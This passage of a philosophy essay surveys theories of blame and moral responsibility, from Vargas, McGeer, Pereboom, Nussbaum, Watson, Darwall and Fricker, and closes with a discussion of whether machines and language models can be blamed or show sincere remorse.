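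Vargas admits that his theory conflicts with some of what people believe. Many feel that nobody can deserve blame if determinism is true, and he thinks they should revise their idea of desert. Tamler Sommers, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Vargas compares this to how people revised their idea of water. They once thought water was an indivisible element, and when they discovered that it was made of other elements, they changed their idea of it rather than concluding that it didn't exist. Sommers objects that scientists did conclude that phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, didn't exist, and that Vargas never shows why responsibility is more like water than like phlogiston.

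Vargas also accepts that blame could lose its justification. He writes that the present case for keeping the practice "is not a warrant in perpetuity". The circumstances that help people act morally, which he calls their moral ecology, vary between cultures and periods, and the right rules for blame vary with them.

### McGeer on expecting people to respond to reasons

Victoria McGeer thinks blame can help people develop the ability it assumes they have. An angry person treats the offender as someone who can understand the complaint and do better. Because people care what others think of them, the offender will often try to justify the act, dispute what it meant or make amends, each of which requires some thought about what others could reasonably expect. McGeer calls this scaffolding. Jefferson reports a related argument by McGeer and Philip Pettit that imagined reactions help too. A player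 about to keep all 20 tokens may imagine having to explain himself, and so notice a reason to contribute that he would otherwise have missed.

If McGeer is right, people's ability to respond to reasons depends partly on the company they keep, and someone may become less capable if nobody expects anything of them. She therefore thinks that a killer whose horrific childhood left him with only the beginnings of a moral capacity is exactly the sort of person to hold responsible, because doing so may develop that capacity. Wallace's question about fairness is pressing here, since it seems hard on the killer to hold him now to demands he may only be able to meet later.

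McGeer thinks that people who kept this goal constantly in mind would defeat it, and she compares blame with friendship. Friendship makes the world better, but someone who helps a friend only after calculating whether the time would do more good elsewhere is hardly a friend. People who want the good of friendship therefore have reason to think like friends. They also need to notice when friendship is leading them to act badly, and McGeer adopts Pettit's suggestion that unusual circumstances can serve as red lights. In an example she takes from Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett, people help a friend move house without deliberating, but they don't respond that way when the friend asks for help moving a body. Signs of delusion or incapacity serve as red lights for blame, because they make people stop and consider whether the objective attitude would be better.

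This gives McGeer a better answer to the charge of rule worship, since a red light allows people to set the rules aside. But the method fails when there is no red light. For example, a manager who humiliates junior staff over small mistakes may never encounter anything that makes him pause.

McGeer and Vargas disagree about who counts as responsible. Vargas explains what responsible people can do separately from why blame is worthwhile. According to Jefferson, McGeer fears that the practice of blame might then do enough good to justify blaming people who aren't responsible. Jefferson tries to prevent this by defining responsible people as those whose moral agency benefits when others hold them responsible. One odd result is that, strictly, nobody can be blameworthy after death, although Jefferson allows that the dead were blameworthy while they lived.

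Jefferson admits that the worry arises again in another form, because blaming someone who can't benefit might still improve the onlookers. She answers that such a person has a right not to be blamed, and doubts that onlookers would improve. Her example is severely autistic teenagers who can't speak and attack their families under stress. Treating them as fully blameworthy would be cruel and would teach nobody what it takes to be a moral agent.

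### A broken promise

Suppose Ella, who is fifteen, promised to look after her little brother on Saturday night so their father could work an extra shift. She went to a party instead, and her father lost the pay.

On Smart's theory, Ella's father should tell her off if doing so will make her more reliable. If she becomes stubborn whenever anyone criticises her, and a cheerful silence would work better, he has no reason to blame her, however selfish she was. And if a loud scene would teach her brother to keep his own promises, her father has a reason to make one, even if Ella missed Saturday because she was ill.

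On Vargas's theory, her father should ask whether, on Saturday, she remembered the promise and could have kept it. If so, and she simply preferred the party, she deserves a reproach whether or not she takes notice of it. She doesn't deserve one if she was ill. The effects of blame matter only if he wonders whether parents should blame teenagers for broken promises at all. He must then think about how people in general learn to keep their word.

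McGeer would add that his anger may help Ella to change. She may not yet be someone who keeps a promise when something better turns up, but by treating her as if she were, he gives her an occasion to become that person. She might reply that he announced the plan without asking her, and he would then have to consider whether she was right. If she apologises and means it, he has reason to forgive her. The exchange would probably go badly if she could tell that he was only acting angry to improve her. If he learned that she had hardly slept for weeks and had gone out because she couldn't bear to be at home, that would be a red light, and he should stop being angry and find out what was wrong. Jefferson thinks that responsibility comes in degrees, so even without a red light he should explain more and punish less than he would with an adult.

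Vargas and McGeer give a much better description than Smart of what parents do. But they can justify it only if blame makes people more responsive to moral reasons than the alternatives would. Jefferson acknowledges that this is an empirical question. She cites Hanna Pickard's work on how irrational and unhelpful blame can be, and concludes that people should, where they can, give up any kind of blame that turns out not to help.

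### Was Strawson a consequentialist?

McGeer also attributes her theory to Strawson, though she acknowledges that most of his readers disagree. On her interpretation, the ultimate reason for having reactive attitudes is that they regulate behaviour, while a person's ability to respond to the demand justifies directing them at that person. She points out that Strawson accuses the optimist of "a one-eyed utilitarianism", which suggests that he would have accepted a more complete utilitarianism.

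Strawson also objected to treating people as things to control, and McGeer tries to accommodate this by making the method part of the goal. Someone who wants to change a friend's mind may give arguments with that aim in mind, but the aim doesn't entitle her to use a hypnotic drug. Likewise, McGeer says, the good that blame serves is regulation *through* reactive attitudes, which no pill or fine could supply. This excludes manipulation, but it also weakens the claim that effects justify blame, because if the good result already includes blaming people, no other method could do better.

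Alvarez (2021), in *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and 'The Problem of Blame'*, argues that Strawson thought the practice as a whole neither needed a justification nor could have one. On her reading, the optimist and the pessimist are both wrong to look for one. Strawson's text supports her reading, because he treats bad results as a reason against particular practices only, and considers the whole framework only as an imaginary choice. McGeer's theory doesn't depend on Strawson's authority, though, because she also argues for it on its own merits.

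### Pereboom on protest without desert

Derk Pereboom agrees with the pessimist that ordinary blame presupposes desert, and argues that nobody deserves blame. Caruso and Pereboom call desert basic when a wrongdoer deserves the harm of blame or punishment simply for having done wrong, not because any good will come of it. They deny that human beings are ever responsible in this sense.

Pereboom's best-known argument, from *Living Without Free Will* (2001), describes four versions of a murder in which a man called Plum kills someone for selfish reasons that he has thought over, without feeling compelled. In the first, neuroscientists steer his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they only programmed him at the beginning of his life. In the third, strict training at home and in his community made him as he is. In the fourth, he grew up normally in a world where determinism is true.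 Most people think that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first case. Pereboom finds no difference between any case and the next that could make him deserve it, because causes beyond his control settle what he does in all four. He concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the fourth case either. Pereboom thinks Plum still wouldn't deserve blame if determinism were false, since an act that depended on chance would be no more under his control.

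Some critics reply that constant steering leaves Plum with no agency of his own, so that case differs from the others. Others insist that if Plum really reasons for himself, he deserves blame in all four cases. The first group still has to explain why programming at birth differs from a bad upbringing, and the second has to accept blaming a man whose every thought someone else arranged.

Pereboom would keep much of what people do when they blame each other. In *The Stance of Moral Protest*, he describes blame as a protest that does not suppose the wrongdoer deserves pain. Its aims are to protect people, help the wrongdoer grow morally, repair the relationship and restore the victim's integrity. Wrongdoers may feel regret, which can hurt, but need not feel guilt, which for Pereboom includes the thought that one deserves the pain. *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, a commentary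 on his work, describes such blame in practice. The blamer asks wrongdoers to explain their reasoning, tells them the act was wrong, and asks them to work on whatever disposed them to do it.

Ella's father could do all of this. Caruso and Pereboom also allow that people who cause harm may owe compensation, because the injured person has rights. He could therefore ask her for part of the lost pay. But if she were still miserable on Wednesday, Vargas's rules might permit him to think that she deserved it, while Pereboom would have him ask only whether the misery was doing any good.

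The same goes for praise. Caruso and Pereboom quote Albert Einstein, who denied in a 1929 interview that he had free will and said, "I claim credit for nothing." They think people can still call him exceptionally original, since this describes him without implying that he deserves anything. Someone who thanks a generous player could similarly mean that the gift was kind and welcome, and hope to encourage more like it.

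A protest that serves none of Pereboom's aims is pointless, which seems to bring back Smart's problem with useless blame. But many protests that won't change the wrongdoer still serve the aim of defending the victim's integrity. Someone who protests against a bully who is beyond reform, for example, can still stand up for the person he bullied. The account also gives innocent people some protection, since nobody can sincerely protest against an act that never took place. Pereboom still needs something besides his aims to explain why a useful *insincere* protest would be wrong.

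### Nussbaum on payback

Martha Nussbaum's case against anger in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) doesn't depend on any view of free will. Like Aristotle, she thinks angry people believe someone has wrongfully damaged something they care about, and want the wrongdoer to suffer for it. She argues that people who imagine this suffering will make up for their loss are thinking magically, because it brings nothing back. The wish for payback makes sense if they are concerned about their standing relative to the wrongdoer, since payback lowers the wrongdoer's. But Nussbaum thinks caring so much about relative standing is a moral fault.

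The public goods game illustrates both points. Three contributors who pay to punish a free rider get none of their losses back and end up slightly poorer. They gain only relative to the free rider, whose lead over them shrinks from 20 tokens to 4. A contributor who cares about neither payback nor the lead could still punish to raise future contributions. Nussbaum wouldn't object to that aim, but it is a plan for the future, which isn't anger on her definition.

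Nussbaum recognises a borderline kind of anger, which she calls Transition-Anger. People who feel it are outraged, but they focus entirely on preventing the wrong from happening again. She finds it in Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which moves from a bitter account of injustice to a future that Black and white Americans could share. She also grants that ordinary anger can alert people to a wrong, move them to act and deter offenders, but she wants angry people to turn to the future as soon as they can.

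Her argument works only if a wish for payback is part of anger itself. Strawson's account of forgiveness suggests that people who have been wronged often want something else, which is for the wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong and disown the attitude behind it. An apology may hurt the person who makes it, but the victim need not want it because it hurts. If Ella's father stops being angry as soon as she understands what she did, it is hard to see a wish for payback in his anger. Nussbaum's description does fit anger that lasts until the other person has suffered enough, and such anger is common.

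### Blame that polices people with less power

Kate Manne objects to who gets blamed and for what. In *Down Girl* (2017) she argues that misogyny enforces a social order in which women owe men attention, care and deference. Women who withhold these things, or who compete for positions that men expect to hold, meet hostility. The people who show it need not hate women in general and may sincerely feel indignant at someone who strikes them as cold or selfish. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, a paper on how people blame robots for errors, draw on Manne to argue that reactive attitudes often police vulnerable groups instead of tracking moral judgements.

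A person's own guilt can also enforce bad norms. Stedtler and Leventi cite Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. By the rules Huck has learned, he ought to send Jim back, and he is tormented by guilt for not doing so. In feeling guilty, he sincerely demands something monstrous of himself.

Stedtler and Leventi also revisit Strawson's example of the trodden hand, changing the hand to a foot. Strawson's story assumes that the person who treads on the victim will take her complaint seriously. A victim of low standing may get no apology, and then learns that others may disrespect people like her. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Michelle Ciurria's work reports her argument that people tend to see members of marginalised groups as less rational and yet blame them more. If blame went along with taking someone seriously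 as a person, as Strawson thought, people should blame these groups less.

This is awkward for McGeer, who says that even angry blame flatters offenders by implying that they can do better. Jeppsson (2024), in *Retributivism and the objective attitude*, answers with a story about her first dog. Trainers at the time taught a dog a command, waited until they thought it had learned, and then punished it for disobeying. The punishment showed that they thought the dog could obey, but it didn't show the kind of respect Strawson had in mind. Jeppsson concludes that blame expresses full respect only when it is reciprocal, so that the people blamed can blame in return and expect a hearing. Ella's father meets this condition if she can tell him that he should have asked her first, but the manager who humiliates his staff doesn't if they would lose their jobs for complaining.

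Defenders of blame have taken the point seriously. Argetsinger and Vargas (2022), in *What's the Relationship Between the Theory and Practice of Moral Responsibility?*, argue that experimental studies of bias make it hard for one theory both to explain the foundations of responsibility and to guide people in real situations. Alvarez reports Catriona Mackenzie's warning that the features of blame that supposedly build up people's abilities can also contribute to structural injustice. For example, a family that scolds a girl for every lapse in helpfulness, but never scolds her brother, may train her to be very responsive to other people's expectations, which isn't clearly moral growth.

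The evidence of bias more clearly supports reforming blame than giving it up. Manne's readers are likely to feel indignant about what she describes, and a group that stopped condemning people would also stop condemning the men who punish women for speaking up.

### Srinivasan and Cherry in defence of anger

Amia Srinivasan's *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) begins with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley, on the motion that the American dream had been achieved at the expense of Black Americans. Srinivasan is interested in a common reply to people like Baldwin, that anger, however understandable, only makes things worse.

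Srinivasan argues that anger can be apt even when it backfires. Apt anger fits what happened, much as admiration fits a great painting whether or not admiring it does anyone any good. For anger to be apt, someone must really have done wrong, and the angry person must be angry about that wrong. If a firm sacks its Black employees and a man who works there is furious only because he now has more work, his anger is not apt, although the sackings do deserve anger. Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, rejects the requirement that a person's reason for being angry must match the fact that justifies the anger, but agrees that anger can be right even when it is bound to make matters worse.

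If anger can be apt without being useful, victims of injustice often face a choice that other people don't. They can feel the anger that their situation calls for and suffer the consequences, or suppress it to protect their own interests. Srinivasan calls this an affective injustice, a wrong that concerns people's emotions and adds to the original one. Josie Roux (2025), in *Calm Down, You'll Make It Worse*, argues that Nussbaum's Transition-Anger is a clear example, because Nussbaum asks people with good reason to be angry to move on as fast as they can. Nussbaum could reply that she gives everyone the same advice, but following it is a greater burden for people who have more to be angry about.

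Myisha Cherry puts more weight on what anger can achieve. In *The Case for Rage* (2021), she distinguishes several kinds of anger at racism, including one that aims to wipe out its targets. She defends another, which she names after the poet Audre Lorde, in which people use their anger to change unjust conditions for everyone. In *Political Anger* (2022), she also suggests that arguments over whether anger backfires would go better if philosophers distinguished its kinds and noticed the burdens they impose by telling people to moderate it or give it up.

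Cherry distinguishes between kinds of anger, and the kind she defends is forward-looking, like Nussbaum's Transition-Anger. Nussbaum could welcome much of it, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Srinivasan is further from Nussbaum, because she thinks anger can be worth feeling as a way of recognising injustice, even when it will change nothing.

### Facts and fairness

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Vargas and McGeer believe that people who blame one another become more sensitive to moral reasons, and Pereboom believes that protest would do as well without the idea of desert. A careful comparison of families or schools that raised children with blame that appeals to desert and those that used only protest would bear directly on both claims. Experiments in which people pay to punish free riders bear on them less directly, because people may contribute more only to avoid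 the penalty. Evidence could also show whether angry people usually want payback, whether angry movements win more or less often than calm ones, and whether people blame women more than men for the same act.

Such evidence would not show whether anyone deserves to suffer for doing wrong. Pereboom and his critics could agree on everything that happened in Plum's brain and still disagree about that. Measurements also could not show whether improving a whole school would justify blaming one innocent boy. Vargas and Jefferson appeal to fairness, not results, when they rule out blaming him.

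Some disputes involve both. Suppose researchers proved that the anger of an oppressed group delayed reform by a year. Nussbaum would have a strong argument for restraint. Srinivasan could accept the finding but would still ask why the people who suffered the injustice should also have to keep calm about it.

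## The view that blame is a demand addressed to someone who can answer

Many of Strawson's followers think that blame addresses the person who did wrong. A partner who says "You took our money" to a free rider wants him to answer, either by explaining himself or by admitting the fault and being sorry. A fine might get him to contribute in the next round, but it could not give his partner that answer. If the purpose of blame is to get such an answer, only someone who can answer is a proper target, and philosophers disagree about who that includes.

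### Watson on what a demand requires

Strawson's account of exemptions doesn't explain why people suspend the demand for goodwill toward a spiteful child or a man who is rude under great strain, though both show ill will of a sort. Gary Watson (2012), in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French version of his 1987 essay "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil", proposes that exemptions mark the limits of what people can intelligibly demand. Telech (2021), in *Praise as Moral Address*, credits Watson with the idea that reactive attitudes are "incipient forms of communication", something like messages that a person has begun to form and may never send.

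A moral demand makes sense only if the person it is addressed to can understand it. Young children may not grasp that words can hurt, or what it means to show someone reasonable regard. Scolding them often has good effects, as Watson points out, but it fails as a moral demand because they can't yet understand it. For Smart, unlike Watson, the good effects would be enough.

A man who is rude under strain does understand the demand. Watson suggests that resenting him is still inappropriate, because his usual self rejects the rudeness as firmly as his victim does. Watson admits that this explanation needs more work, since someone could reply that the outburst shows what the man is like under strain. He also sees a difficulty in treating guilt as a demand, because a demand seems to need two people and guilt is directed at oneself.

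Praise raises a further problem. Telech notes that philosophers who follow Watson tend to treat the message as a demand. That fits a complaint about littering, but someone who thanks a stranger for picking up other people's litter isn't demanding anything. If gratitude is also a message, it must be a different kind.

### Robert Harris

Watson tests his idea on a real murderer, quoting at length from press accounts. In July 1978 Robert Harris, who was 25, and his younger brother Daniel wanted a car for a bank robbery in California. Harris took one at gunpoint from two sixteen-year-old friends, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, who were eating lunch in it. He told them they would not be hurt, then shot them both as they walked away. About fifteen minutes later he ate one of their hamburgers. He laughed at Daniel for feeling sick, and said it would be fun to pose as policemen and break the news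 to the boys' parents. Other prisoners on death row were collecting money for sweets and drinks to celebrate Harris's execution.

The philosopher Lawrence Stern wrote that people who disapprove of someone normally suppose that he shares their principles or could come to share them. Harris told one of his sisters that he had chosen the road to hell and had nothing more to say. If blame makes sense only towards someone who might join in a moral conversation, Harris is exempt, even though hardly anyone seems to deserve blame more, and anyone can escape blame by becoming wicked enough.

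Watson avoids this result by distinguishing failure to understand a demand from refusal to accept it. Unlike a small child, Harris understood the demand, and his silence was a way of rejecting everyone who might make demands of him. People can therefore address him, but only to denounce him, without hope of a proper reply.

Watson then describes Harris's childhood. Harris was born more than two months early, hours after a blow to his mother's stomach. His father, a violent drunk with two convictions for sexually assaulting his daughters, denied that the baby was his. His mother came to blame him for her misery, and once bloodied his nose when he tried to get close to her. At ten he cried through *Bambi*. In his teens he went to a federal youth prison, where he was raped several times and twice cut his wrists. By adulthood he was torturing animals and laughing about it.

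Most people who read this find that their indignation changes, for reasons that are hard to explain. The story doesn't excuse Harris, since nothing in it suggests that he killed the boys by accident or without malice. It may show that he had lost the capacity for friendship and sympathy, but the murders had already shown that, and they made people angrier. Watson also doubts that determinism explains the change. Readers think "no wonder", which is weaker than "it had to happen", and most of Harris's eight siblings managed to lead fairly normal lives.

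His own explanation is that readers feel sympathy for the boy Harris was and indignation at the man he became, both with good reason, and can't combine them into one response. He adds that readers may also suspect they would have turned out as badly in Harris's place, which makes them less confident about condemning him, though it doesn't make him any less cruel.

This accurately describes how people react, but it does little to support the theory of blame as communication. Learning about Harris's childhood changed how readers felt about making the demand, not how well he could understand it. Watson himself concludes that holding people responsible is philosophically less innocent than Strawson believed.

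### Darwall on the authority to demand

Stephen Darwall asks what entitles anyone to make such demands. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You could try to make him see that your pain is bad, which would give him the same reason to end it that any passer-by has. You could instead tell him to get off because he has no right to be there and owes it to you to move. Unlike the first appeal, this claims authority over what he does.

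Darwall calls reasons of this second sort second-personal. In *Authority and Second-Personal Reasons for Acting* he explains that they depend on claims, and that people must be able to address those claims to whoever they apply to. A review of his book *The Second Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid, a private who refuses it wrongs the sergeant, whether or not the push-ups would have helped anyone.

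In the 3:16 AM interview *From the Second Person*, Darwall says that a person who blames someone implicitly addresses a demand to him and "assumes the authority to hold him or her accountable". Someone who feels guilty does the same to himself. On this view, blame can go wrong even when the charge is true, because the person blaming may lack that authority. When free riders punished other free riders in the experiment by Weber and colleagues, those punished could have asked what right the punishers had to complain.

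Darwall also uses this idea to explain why good results are the wrong kind of reason for blame. It might do a great deal of good if a passing civilian could give the private orders, but that wouldn't give her a sergeant's authority over him. Likewise, nobody gains the authority to demand an apology just because the apology would do good.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Darwall thinks that ideas such as authority, valid demand and accountability can only be defined in terms of one another. If so, no one can work out from the definitions alone which claims to authority are genuine. Kate Manne describes men who feel indignant when women withhold deference, and these men also assume that they may demand it. To show that they are wrong, their critics need an argument about what people owe each other.

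### Fricker on remorse

In *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014), Miranda Fricker asks what the blamer is trying to achieve. In what she takes to be the most basic case, I wrong you and you let me know, with feeling, that I am at fault, perhaps in words or by pointedly leaving the room. She calls this Communicative Blame, and thinks its purpose is to make the wrongdoer feel remorse, by which she means a painful perception of the wrong he has done. If it succeeds, the two people's understandings of what happened become more alike. She adds that blame can also bring their motives closer together, because it may treat the wrongdoer as already moved by a reason that has not yet moved him.

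*Minimalist Blame* (Fricker 2025) takes its main example from Jane Austen's *Emma*. At a picnic, Emma Woodhouse makes a cruel joke about Miss Bates, a talkative older woman who has known her since she was a baby. When Mr Knightley reproaches her, Emma blushes but tries to laugh it off, saying that Miss Bates probably didn't understand. He tells her that Miss Bates understood perfectly. Emma says that there is something ridiculous about Miss Bates, and he agrees, adding that he wouldn't mind the joke so much if Miss Bates were rich. But she is poor and likely to become poorer, he says, and Emma's position obliges her to be kind.

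Emma knew she had made a joke at someone's expense. Mr Knightley makes her see how much it mattered, partly by granting what is true in her defence. Fricker thinks blame should always leave room for this kind of exchange, because injured people can exaggerate or misread what happened to them. A victim who has decided in advance on the only reply she will accept isn't seeking a shared understanding with the wrongdoer.

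Pereboom objects to blame that supposes wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Fricker replies that Communicative Blame imposes only the pain of remorse, and that seeing the truth about one's own conduct may hurt but can't be a harm. If so, the blamer has no harm to justify and doesn't need the idea of basic desert. This is persuasive for a private talk between friends. But a rebuke in front of colleagues, however true, also takes away some of the person's standing, and that loss needs a justification.

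She knows that much blame is nothing like Mr Knightley's. *What's the Point of Blame?* lists ways it goes wrong. People demand heroism, or blame someone for not knowing what nobody in that culture could have known. They let a grievance spread into parts of a relationship where it doesn't belong. A parent who shouts "You hateful child!" at a boy for a passing burst of jealousy treats the jealousy as part of his character, and may help to make it so. Some people warn of every possible risk so that they can find fault whenever something goes wrong.

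Fricker thinks people would do better to give up styles of blame that don't aim at understanding, such as the vengeful kind. Like Vargas, she judges the practice of blame by its effects, but the effect she looks for is mutual understanding, which no one could produce by trickery or a fine.

### Uptake and compliance

All these philosophers think blame succeeds when it gets uptake. In *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, Macnamara reports general agreement that uptake means sincerely acknowledging one's fault, typically by feeling guilty and showing it through apology and amends. To show why the addressee matters, she imagines telling her children to clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears and does it for them, the rooms are clean but the demand has failed, because Macnamara wanted the children to do it in response to being told.

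Three free riders might respond differently to a rebuke from the other players. The first contributes 20 tokens in the next round because he expects a fine of 18 if he doesn't. The second apologises because everyone is looking at him. The third sees that he took advantage of the others' generosity, and is sorry. Only the third has given uptake, even if the game ends before he can contribute again.

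The difference matters to a group that wants to maintain a norm, because the first man will probably stop contributing when the fines stop, while the third may continue when nobody is watching. But the group can't see remorse directly, only apologies and contributions, and the first two men can supply both.

Macnamara sets out an argument from uptake to a conclusion about who can be responsible:

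1. A responsible agent is someone who can fill the role of the person blamed.
2. Blame is a message addressed to that person.
3. Nobody can fill the role of addressee without the capacities needed for uptake.
4. Uptake of blame includes guilt, which is a way of feeling the moral weight of what one has done.
5. Responsible agents must therefore be able to appreciate moral considerations, as well as being intelligent.

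Writers disagree about the details of the fourth step. Darwall and Watson emphasise the ability to recognise another person's authority. David Shoemaker, in a 2007 article that Macnamara discusses, thinks that blame also invites the wrongdoer to feel what the victim feels, so the wrongdoer must be capable of empathy. The argument is usually about psychopaths, who can reason well but appear to lack moral feeling, but it applies just as directly to machines.

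### Blame that nobody hears

People often blame others without telling them. T. M. Scanlon objects that resentment is a private state of mind, and that only its expression communicates. Macnamara thinks that calling resentment "incipient" communication does little to answer him. She distinguishes instead between a message and the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign sitting in the owner's garage is still a message, because it has content and its function is to get people to keep off the land.

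To show that resentment has the function of producing guilt, she borrows an account of function from the philosophy of biology. On this account, the function of hearts is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and this helps explain why hearts exist now. Similarly, she argues, earlier resentment often led wrongdoers to feel guilty and make amends. This held communities together, and people who grow up in such communities learn to care about moral values and so to feel resentment themselves.

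There is little evidence for this. Macnamara cites research showing that faces express basic emotions and that other people react to them, but admits that nobody has shown that resentful faces produce guilt. That research includes a finding that angry faces produce fear. A frightened wrongdoer may comply without acknowledging anything, so resentment might have survived because it intimidates people. Her account requires resentment to produce guilt often enough to explain why resentment persists, and at present only everyday experience supports this.

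Fricker treats silent blame as a later variation on the spoken kind. Holgado (2019), in *What's the Point of Silent Blame?*, argues that Fricker never successfully connects the two. People can also blame without feeling. In an example from *What's the Point of Blame?*, two friends listening to the news blame different sides for a failed pay negotiation in France, and neither cares much. Each has found fault with someone, but it is a stretch to say that they are addressing a message to the people they blame.

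Macnamara accepts that blame addressed to a dead ruler misfires, because nobody is left to receive it. She says it seems right anyway because resentment also represents the ruler as having shown ill will, which can be true. Angela Smith says that people who blame the slaveholders of the American South want the living community to go on acknowledging those wrongs. Smith's explanation is more natural, because it gives the blame a purpose it can still achieve among the living, though it can't reach the slaveholders themselves.

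Matthew Talbert raises the harder case of prisoners in Nazi concentration camps. They surely condemned their guards, and their condemnation still had a point even though the guards were unmoved. Talbert infers that people can properly blame someone who is incapable of uptake. Macnamara reports Watson's answer that hardened killers occasionally come back to morality because they still care about some people and some values, whereas a psychopath has nothing to come back to. Macnamara compares blaming a psychopath to promising a donkey a carrot, which goes wrong because a donkey can't be a party to a promise, not because the donkey will be disappointed.

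The comparison works only if blame, like a promise, always needs a second party, and Talbert denies that it does. He thinks prisoners can protest simply to affirm their own worth. Macnamara concedes that a full defence would need a theory of what makes someone eligible for a role, which she doesn't have.

### Blame as a signal to other people

If blame can have a point when the wrongdoer will never respond, perhaps its main audience is everyone else. David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas defend this idea in *Moral Torch Fishing* (2021). The title refers to a laborious way of catching fish on the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk. Anthropologists have explained the practice as a way for fishermen to show how hard they are willing to work. Shoemaker and Vargas think blame similarly signals that the blamer knows the group's norms and is committed to them.

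A signal is more believable when it is hard to fake. People who condemn a free rider risk an angry reply or a lost friendship, and someone who doesn't care about the norm has little reason to take that risk. This gives one answer to the puzzle of second-order free riding. The contributor who spends 2 tokens on punishment gets nothing back from the free rider, but onlookers may now prefer her as a partner.

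Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested whether punishing selfishness signals trustworthiness in *Third-Party Punishment as a Costly Signal of Trustworthiness* (2016). A player who had lost nothing learned that someone had behaved selfishly towards a third person, and could pay to punish him. Another player, who knew whether the first had punished, then decided how much money to entrust to them. The first player could return a share or keep everything. People entrusted more money to players who had punished than to those who hadn't, and the punishers did return more. When players could also help the victim directly, fewer of them punished, and punishing became a weaker sign of trustworthiness. Helping was a strong sign whether or not players could also punish.

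These results show that people draw conclusions about those who punish and that the conclusions have some basis. They don't show that blame exists in order to signal, since something done for other reasons can still reveal a person's character. Players in the experiment also paid money to punish, while most blame consists of words or feelings. And silent blame is at least as much of a problem for Shoemaker and Vargas's view as for Macnamara's, because nobody receives the signal.

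The two theories differ most clearly over when blame succeeds. For Fricker, Mr Knightley's reproach would have failed if Emma had never felt sorry, whereas on the signalling theory it would have succeeded if someone at the picnic had overheard it and thought better of him. People who blame in order to be seen blaming also have little reason to stop when the wrongdoer apologises, and may gain by being harsher than the wrong deserves. This fairly describes some public condemnation, but not Mr Knightley's reproach, since he takes Emma aside to talk to her.

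### Whether a machine can answer

A machine is as good a target as any for someone who condemns only to signal to onlookers, since they can still hear her. But if blame demands an answer, the machine must be able to give one. A language model can produce a fluent apology when a user reproaches it, but the apology counts as uptake only if it sincerely acknowledges fault.

Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms can't be moral agents because they don't feel anything. She thinks nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing pain from experience. In her view, an algorithm can at most list values and give each a number for its importance. It can't care about them, so it can't act for moral reasons. Her argument is strongest if moral understanding has to come from feeling. A critic could reply that people understand the wrong in many injuries they have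 never suffered, though they do so by drawing on injuries they have suffered.

Some philosophers apply Strawson's test to machines. They ask whether people are disposed to respond to a machine with reactive attitudes, and whether it really has the capacities that members of the moral community ordinarily have. These include the ability to feel such attitudes and to recognise other people's attitudes as demands. A system that only imitates these capacities is exempt from blame, much as a coffee table is when someone bangs a knee on it, and adding millions of such systems to society wouldn't change that. But the test doesn't require a biological body, so a future machine with the right emotional capacities would qualify, and resenting it could then be appropriate.

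It is hard to tell real remorse from imitation. One proposal is to follow researchers who study octopuses, and credit a machine with a humanlike capacity only when nothing else explains its behaviour. This may be too strict for language models. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of remorse, so imitation will always be another possible explanation of what they write.

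Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, thinks that these standards are higher than the ones people actually use. Nobody can inspect another person's motives, so people praise and blame each other for what they do, and those who reliably keep the rules count as responsible members of the community. Robots that reliably kept the same rules would also count. Anyone who wants to exclude them should add another condition for membership, such as sentience, because a more demanding idea of responsibility would probably exclude many humans too.

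Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to see the end of a match. Gogoshin says the man already knew that promises matter, so he learns nothing new about that from his friend's resentment. But the resentment is unpleasant, which makes him less likely to break a promise again. In this way people condition one another to follow rules, and the practice may even get in the way of acting for moral reasons.

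Emma's case suggests a reply, since she knew that people shouldn't mock their friends and still needed Mr Knightley to make her see what she had done. The man at the match may likewise know that he broke a promise without having thought about his friend carrying a wardrobe downstairs alone. His friend's resentment can make him think about that, as well as hurt him. And a record of reliable conduct shows that a robot seldom needs blaming, but not whether it can understand a complaint, which the person it has injured will want to know when it does break a rule.

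Gogoshin reports that Christian List would hold an artificial system responsible if it can make and act on judgements about right and wrong, obtain the information it needs, and control its choices. Companies arguably meet these conditions through their ethics committees and compliance departments. Daniel Tigard thinks a machine might be answerable for its judgements without being accountable in the sense that requires regard for other people.

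*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers for its own purposes and can separate. For instance, a society could let people sanction an AI system that signs contracts, without first deciding whether the system is conscious. This might well solve problems about who pays when a contract goes wrong. But such sanctions aim at compliance or compensation, and a system can provide both without the remorse that Fricker is looking for.

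One can also ask whether a machine can blame people. In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho argues that people have some reasons for action simply because they take part in human relationships. A stranger who sees a woman fall on the stairs has such a reason to show concern, and she has reason to resent him if he walks past. A robot without feelings or a sense of self takes no part in these relationships, however well it behaves, and Ho concludes that it is also less suited to blame people. In Darwall's terms, a machine could be right that someone had done wrong and still lack the authority to demand an apology.

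### What people do when a machine causes harm

Many people blame machines, regardless of what philosophers conclude. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a short story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company, or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. The pollution either made many people seriously ill because the season was dry, or did no harm because of heavy rain. Each participant read one of the twelve resulting versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

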